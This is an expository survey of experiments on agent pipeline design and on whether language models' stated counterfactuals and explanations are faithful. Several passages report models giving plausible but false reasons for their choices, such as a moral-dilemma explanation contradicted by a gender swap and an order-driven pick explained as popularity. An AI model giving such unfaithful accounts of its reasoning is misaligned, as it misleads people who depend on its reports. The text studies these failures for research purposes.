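Automated designers often change several components before anyone tests them separately. Lin and colleagues' harness system changed four parts of its coding agent over ten rounds. To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers put the new parts into the original harness one at a time and ran each version on the same 89 command-line tasks. The middleware in the table is code that intervenes between steps, for example to force a final check.

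| Harness | All 89 tasks | Change | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | | 51.7% |
| New long-term memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

The three positive gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full system gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, the new memory alone beat the full system by 10 points. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to check its work before finishing. With all of them in place, the agent repeats these checks and uses up steps that long tasks need.

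That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small for 89 tasks. The percentages are consistent with two attempts per task, so the middleware's gain and the prompt's loss are each 4 attempts out of 178. If all attempts were independent, a difference between two harnesses would have a standard error of almost 5 points, though running both on the same tasks probably lowers it to 3 or 4. The 3.8-point gap between 11.1 and 7.3 is even less certain, because it combines five measured scores. The memory's lead on the hard tasks is 6 attempts out of 60.

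The results also don't show that the new prompt makes the full system worse. Lin and colleagues note that the prompt's 79 lines of rules rely on the other three parts, so, like the instruction about dated passages, it could be valuable only in combination. Removing it from the full system would test this. The table covers six of the 16 possible combinations of the four parts, and computing the parts' Shapley values would require the other ten.

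### Turning each reason into a test

A designer can plan such experiments while still building the system. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that does this for programs and machine learning methods. A language model proposes a set of design decisions. Before testing each one, it writes down the rationale, the expected effect, the conditions that the effect requires, and a test with a pass mark. Another model reviews whether the test fits the claim.

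The control version keeps every earlier decision that the tested one depends on. In the document example, the agent tests the date labels first. Their purpose is to supply dates, so the test might require that 95% of passages carry the right date, whether or not accuracy improves. The agent then tests the instruction by comparing labels plus instruction with labels alone. If it had tested each against the original pipeline, it would have rejected both. When two decisions have no separate purpose that the agent can test, it tests them together and credits them jointly. The agent orders the tests using a chart of the dependencies, which must not contain loops.

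Such tests are necessary because the baseline and final scores alone can't show the effect of one decision. Wang and colleagues prove this with two cases that share both scores. Suppose the baseline scores 70% and a system with two new decisions scores 80%. The second decision adds 5 points if the first alone would give 75%, but lowers the score by 5 if the first alone would give 85%. A log that holds only the 70% and the 80% is consistent with both cases, and so is a rationale that describes the second decision as an improvement.

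One published chain of tests examined changes to a program that renders images by following rays of light. The first decision built a tree that groups nearby objects, so that the program could check each ray against fewer of them. It passed a test for correctness. The second decision, recorded as "leaf-size selection", cut the running time from 16.9 seconds to 0.17. The control for that test already contained the tree but was about as slow as the control for the combined test, which took 16.6 seconds, so the tree alone had not made the program faster. A hundredfold speedup is also large for a change in how many objects each leaf of the tree holds. The second change probably also made the renderer start using the tree. The test is therefore strong evidence that the second change sped up the program, but much weaker evidence that leaf size was the reason.

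Wang and colleagues compared DAGLoop with Terminus-2, a general agent for command-line work, on 36 tasks that included speeding up programs and training models. Both used the language model GLM-5.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, DAGLoop averaged 0.6459 and Terminus-2 averaged 0.5831. DAGLoop scored higher on 19 tasks, the same on 7 and lower on 10. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win at least 19 of the 29 untied tasks about 14% of the time.

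Two tasks account for about three quarters of the difference in averages. On fine-tuning an image generator, DAGLoop scored 1 and Terminus-2 scored 0. On serving a language model, they scored 0.738 and 0.001. Over the other 34 tasks, DAGLoop's average lead was only about 0.015. DAGLoop also led with the model's reasoning turned off (0.5485 to 0.4266) and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.5340 to 0.4202).

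The comparison favours DAGLoop in one respect, because its figures are one selected result per task, while those for Terminus-2 are averages of two runs. The researchers also switched off the benchmark's time limits, so they didn't control how much computing each system used.

None of these averages shows that any particular rationale was correct. DAGLoop differs from Terminus-2 in its planning, reviewer, memory of past experiments and tests, and the main comparison measures only their combined effect. Testing each decision without its prerequisites, while keeping the rest of DAGLoop the same, would show what the careful controls contribute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for single decisions doesn't identify a unique causal explanation.

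The individual tests are better evidence about individual decisions, but their strength varies. In the standard configuration, the agent may try each component up to six times, and it keeps the best version that passes. A test can count any measured gain above zero as a pass. If a decision had no effect, and each attempt were independent and equally likely to show a small gain or a small loss, at least one of the six would pass 98% of the time. Such false passes are a concern for a half-point gain in accuracy, but not for a hundredfold speed-up. Repeating measurements and setting the pass mark above the noise would help, and DAGLoop's test format allows both.

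A passed test, like a successful forecast, doesn't show why the agent made the decision, because the test compares two versions of the program and doesn't involve the process that proposed the change.

### Skipping one step at a time

The average effect of a component can also hide large differences between questions. A checker is worth its cost when it catches an error, wastes money when it only confirms a right answer, and does harm when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) measured these effects task by task and used them to decide when to leave a step out.

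Their main pipeline has a planner, two executors that each attempt the task, a verifier that reviews the attempts and a summariser that writes the final answer. For every task, they ran the full pipeline and versions with a single step skipped, keeping the prompts and settings the same. They labelled a skip as safe if the score was at least as good as in the full run. They then trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance that a skip is safe, using the information available to the controller at that point, such as whether the executors agree.

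Xu and colleagues prove that logs of full pipeline runs can't replace these extra runs. Two systems can produce identical logs when the full pipeline runs, even if skipping the verifier never affects the answers in one system and ruins some of them in the other. No method that learns only from those logs can distinguish the two systems. A decision trace that records only complete pipelines has the same limitation.

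The controller skips a step only if the estimated chance that skipping it is safe is above a threshold, which the researchers set using separate tasks. For programming tasks, both executors' programs must also pass the visible tests before the controller can skip the verifier. If the controller can't skip the verifier, it runs it and then considers skipping the summariser. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with savings measured in tokens.

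| Tasks and step that the controller may skip | Accuracy of full pipeline | Accuracy with controller | Tokens saved | Tasks with a skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, verifier | 65.2% | 66.4% | 25.1% | 250 of 250 |
| MATH, summariser | 65.2% | 65.2% | 18.4% | 250 of 250 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), verifier | 88.5% | 88.5% | 20.6% | 173 of 200 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), verifier | 73.0% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 100 of 100 |
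| Programming, first set, either step | 69.0% | 70.0% | 28.5% | 100 of 100 |
| Programming, second set, either step | 63.0% | 63.0% | 31.2% | 100 of 100 |

With Mistral-7B, the savings were 19.1% to 25.3%, and accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 6 points. In three of the Qwen settings, however, the controller skipped the same step on every task, so it amounted to a fixed rule that a plain ablation would also have supported.

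The second programming set shows why the decision sometimes has to depend on the task. Always skipping the verifier lowered accuracy from 63% to 61%, because both executors made the same mistake on two tasks and the verifier had corrected it. The controller skipped the verifier on 57 tasks and the summariser on the other 43 without losing any correct answers.

The 31.2% saving on that set is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Skipping the verifier wherever both programs pass the tests saved 12.9%, and skipping the summariser on all 100 tasks saved 17.0%. A mixture that skips one step per task should therefore save at most about 30%. If the 43 tasks were typical, the mixture would save about 20%.

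The number of tasks also limits the evidence of safety. Xu and colleagues calculate a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the loss rate, based on no lost answers in 100 tasks. On the general knowledge questions, the controller lost one answer. Both executors gave the same wrong answer to a question about viral pandemics, which the full pipeline's verifier had corrected. Accuracy stayed at 73.0% because the controller gained an answer elsewhere. In a similar test with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, always skipping the verifier raised accuracy from 82% to 83% but turned three correct answers into wrong ones.

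## Counterfactuals a language model states without running them

When the selector is a language model, a developer can avoid paying for extra runs by asking the model, in a single call, what would have changed its choice, instead of changing an input and repeating the selection. The model might answer, "With a cheaper reranker I would have chosen B." This reads like the result of an experiment, but it is the model's prediction of its own behaviour, and such predictions are often wrong.

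### Valid and minimal changes

A stated counterfactual is valid if making the change flips the model's answer. It is minimal if no smaller change would flip it. In the invented document example, A scored 82%, B scored 72%, and the rule was to take the more accurate pipeline within the price limit. Suppose a language model had chosen by that rule. "I would have chosen B if A had scored 20%" would be valid but nearly useless, because almost any selector would reject a pipeline that bad. "I would have chosen B if A had scored 80%" names a small change but is invalid, since A would still be ahead. The minimal counterfactual puts A just below 72%, which shows where the choice switches.

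To test validity, researchers have the model answer a question, rewrite the question so that its answer would change, and then answer the rewritten version in a new conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an early test of this kind, and its results depended heavily on the model and dataset. Minimality is harder to test because researchers also need to know how the model would answer all the nearby questions.

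Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured validity for seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows three of the larger ones. The figures in parentheses are from a version of the test where the model could still see the earlier conversation.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
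| Yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan | 90% (77%) | 84% (90%) | 84% (67%) |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 67% (99%) | 53% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tone of financial tweets | 88% (71%) | 82% (100%) | 75% (92%) |
| Tone of film reviews | 94% (86%) | 98% (99%) | 99% (99%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87% (69%) | 84% (98%) | 23% (29%) |
| School mathematics | 13% (61%) | 0% (86%) | 6% (85%) |

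All seven models did badly on mathematics, with a highest rate of 13%. In one problem, a parcel's weight triples, rises by 2 pounds and then doubles. A Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds, and the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22, and when given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked. The researchers asked for answers without any working, so some of these failures are probably arithmetic errors.

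Keeping the earlier conversation in the context raised Mistral's rate on mathematics from 0% to 86%. The rewritten problems were the same, so the model was probably repeating the target number from that conversation. For this reason, a developer learns little by asking a selector in the same conversation to confirm that it would now choose B.

### Asking for the smallest change

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measures minimality using tasks small enough to map completely. Models judged whether a person earns over $50,000 from age and education, whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from four medical and personal details. Each task has between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, and every model answered all of them. The researchers could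 then look up a model's answer to any altered case and find the smallest change that flipped the original answer. The accuracy of the answers didn't matter, because the study tested only whether models could predict their own answers.

The distance between two cases is the average change across the features, each as a share of its range:

distance = (1 / number of features) × Σ (change in feature / range of feature)

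Going from two bedrooms to three, on a range of one to five, is a quarter of the range. With four features, that gives a distance of 1/16, or about 6%. The overshoot of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original case minus the distance of the nearest case that flips the answer.

The researchers first asked for any change that would flip the answer. In a separate version, they asked for the smallest such change and put the distance formula in the prompt. The table gives averages over seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

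| Task | Valid when asked for any change | Overshoot | Valid when asked for the smallest change | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House price | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When the models could make any change, they mostly made very large ones. Asked what would push a house above $1.5 million, o3 set every feature of the house to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually made one too small to switch the prediction. They found an exact minimal counterfactual 15% of the time on average, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any task.

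Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple causes. Llama's answers on the income task were stable, since 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also compare distances, and o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

The more likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 reasoning records from a DeepSeek model and found no case where it tried to. The model often wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Instructions to predict its own answer for at least five candidate changes raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

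The newest models in these two studies, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, validity rose from 3% for the smallest Llama to 94% for the largest Qwen. Across the study's tests, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain in validity of about 12 percentage points.

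These high rates are consistent with the poor results on house prices. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word of a film review but takes it well past the switching point. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but they didn't measure whether a smaller edit would have worked.

They also tried having the model list the words behind its answer before editing them. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this method produced the edits that best matched the words human annotators had marked as important, which made the counterfactuals look more reasonable to a human reader. Validity barely improved, averaging 63% with the list and 62% without it, as calculated from the published results.

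In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues ran a related test on the more recent GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. They studied the models' ordinary written explanations and did not ask them to state counterfactuals. On average, these explanations made observers somewhat better at predicting the models' answers, but some implied a false counterfactual. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

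### Thirty responses before and after each edit

A single rerun can't show whether a stated change works, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this objection to faithfulness tests that treat one output as definitive. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, compare rates instead. Their procedure, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. One language model flags surprising behaviour, and an investigating agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. The agent usually runs 10 to 15 experiments and collects 30 new responses to each edited prompt.

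In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

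Other edits helped narrow down the cause. The error rate was 93% when the function was shown on its own, so the surrounding program wasn't responsible. Renaming only max reduced the error rate to 17%, and renaming only min reduced it to 7%. The error rate was 57% with the names upper and lower. The error therefore seems to come mainly from a pair of names that suggests an upper and a lower limit.

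Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that a given edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the edits in between. With 30 responses on each side and rates near one half, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce a 15-point change but almost certainly not a 50-point one. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

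Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits without running them. It read each original conversation and estimated the probability that a labelled claim about Gemma was true. Over 1,294 claims, its AUROC was 0.814, where guessing gives 0.5. It correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones.

The researchers then gave Opus three tools for reading Gemma's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features.

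| Information available to Opus | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose to 81% on false claims but fell to 63% on true ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

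These results apply to behaviours with fairly clean causes, because the researchers filtered out vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once and effects they couldn't reproduce. Without the filters, the scores were a few points lower, and the tools still didn't help.

### Planted cues and broader questions

Most earlier research on whether models report their real reasons used planted hints. Researchers added a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and compared the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changed, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

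In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to be more open about such hints. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. The training favoured reasoning that made this prediction correct.

The abstract reports a gain of 35 "accuracy points" with hints, but the experiments actually measured the G-mean:

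G-mean = √(share of hint-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

The G-mean suits this task better than accuracy. The training hints changed about 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave to general-knowledge questions. A reader who never suspected the hint would be right about 65% of the time but have a G-mean of zero. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the general-knowledge questions, the trained model scored about 35 points higher than the best result from adjusting its reasoning effort.

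The broader test replaced hints with related questions, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, or changing "most" to "least". Accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. A fifth set, the general-knowledge questions, showed no gain. The 35 and the 2 are on different scales, so their ratio means little. The researchers had also deliberately kept the related questions that were surprising to the second model. But they trained separately for hints and for related questions, and training for one did not carry over to the other.

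Training a model to report one kind of hint may also not generalise to other kinds. In another experiment with general-knowledge questions, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A selector's log can contain both kinds of hint, such as praise for one reranker and a warning about another.

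A planted hint is also unusually easy to report, because it is one conspicuous sentence and the model can learn to look for and mention such sentences. In a pipeline log, the cause of a design choice could be any of dozens of prices, scores, names and earlier failures, or the order in which they appear.

### Training on varied edits

Karvonen and colleagues trained each model to read one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit to that conversation, then answer yes or no. The training examples were varied, with about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. The test asked whether removing a hint would change the model's answer. It would in half the cases, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

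| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in a general-knowledge question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in a general-knowledge question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

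Before training, the small model output "yes" for almost every claim and the large one output "no" for most, so their answers carried little or no information. After training, both also did much better on new conversations, including simulated safety tests unlike the training material. On those tests, their AUROCs came within 0.03 of Opus's.

Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. On new conversations, these explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones. The explanations included confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. Training a selector to supply such details could therefore make its explanations more persuasive but no more reliable.

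Researchers disagree about whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider can't learn. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The disagreement may be due to the different tasks. If self-knowledge adds nothing for pipeline choices, a separate model reading the same log could state the selector's counterfactuals just as well.

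### Admitting only claims that pass a test

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the claims in an explanation before anyone reads it. In the proposed system, a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into separate claims. The system then runs up to three tests on each doubtful claim by editing the input and rerunning the other model. It keeps claims that agree with the results and removes or rewrites those that the results contradict. If a test is inconclusive, the system drops the claim or marks it as uncertain.

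They tried this on three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival and exploration game. A draft explanation might be that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The system removes the iron from the game and checks whether the program still makes the pickaxe.

To score each explanation, another language model derived five predictions from it, and the researchers ran the game-playing program to see which came true. Over 41 situations, 46% of the predictions were correct when the system tested its draft explanation, 17% when it didn't, and 18% when it was told to reflect on the draft instead. The best competing method, a dashboard of standard explanation tools, reached 20%. On questions about what would change the program's behaviour, such as when it would sleep, testing raised accuracy from 11% to 35%.

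More than half the predictions were wrong even with testing. The scores also aren't strictly comparable, because each explanation generates its own predictions and a simple explanation may generate easier ones. Ratings of how informative the explanations were stayed the same, which is some evidence that they hadn't just become vaguer. The rule for rejecting claims may also be too strict, because iron could have influenced the program even if removing it changes nothing.

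### "With a cheaper reranker I would have chosen B"

None of these studies tested a model that selects pipelines, so applying their results to one is an inference. In the closest case, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning turned on, pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. A model that selects from a list of pipelines could also be swayed by their order and give a similarly sensible reason for its choice.

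The selector's sentence about the reranker is also ambiguous. The table shows the results of applying the invented trace's rule, with its limit of 2 cents per question, to three possible meanings.

| Meaning of "a cheaper reranker" | What would change | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same reranker at a lower price | A still scores 82% and costs less than 1.6 cents | A |
| A smaller reranker in A | A needs a new test, but it scores 82% even with no reranker | A, unless the smaller reranker costs it more than 10 points |
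| A cheap reranker added to B | B needs a new test, but it would score only 80% with the large reranker | A, unless the cheap reranker works better than the large one |

If the selector followed this rule, its sentence would almost certainly be false. The real switching point is in the opposite direction, at a price rise of just over 0.4 cents.

But a language model may not follow the rule, so a developer has to test the sentence on the model itself. The first meaning is the easiest to test. The developer lowers the reranker's price in the log, corrects A's total cost and changes nothing else. The selector then chooses 30 times from the original log and 30 times from the edited one, each time in a new conversation without its earlier answer. This takes 60 model calls and no pipeline runs, because the accuracies stay the same.

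If the selector chose B in 2 of the 30 original runs and 24 of the 30 edited ones, the sentence would have good support. If B's count rose only from 2 to 5, the lower price would have made little or no difference. A rise from 2 to 12 is 33 percentage points, which falls between the thresholds of Karvonen and colleagues, so more runs would be needed. Repeating the test at several prices would show roughly where the choice switches, and therefore whether the stated change was the smallest that would switch it. Shuffling the list of pipelines would show whether their order matters more than the price.

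The other two meanings also require measured swaps, because the log has no score for a smaller reranker in A or for a cheap one in B. The developer has to run the new pipeline and then give its score to the selector. If the selector predicts that score instead, its statement about the choice depends on an untested claim about performance.

A pipeline selector could also do better than the models in these studies if its prompt states the rule and it follows that rule, because it can then calculate the switching point from the prices and accuracies in the log. The models that judged house prices had no such rule, and a selector told to pick "the best overall pipeline" would be in much the same position.

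Testing a stated counterfactual requires the same version of the selector's model. If the provider withdraws that version, a test on its replacement shows only what the replacement would choose.
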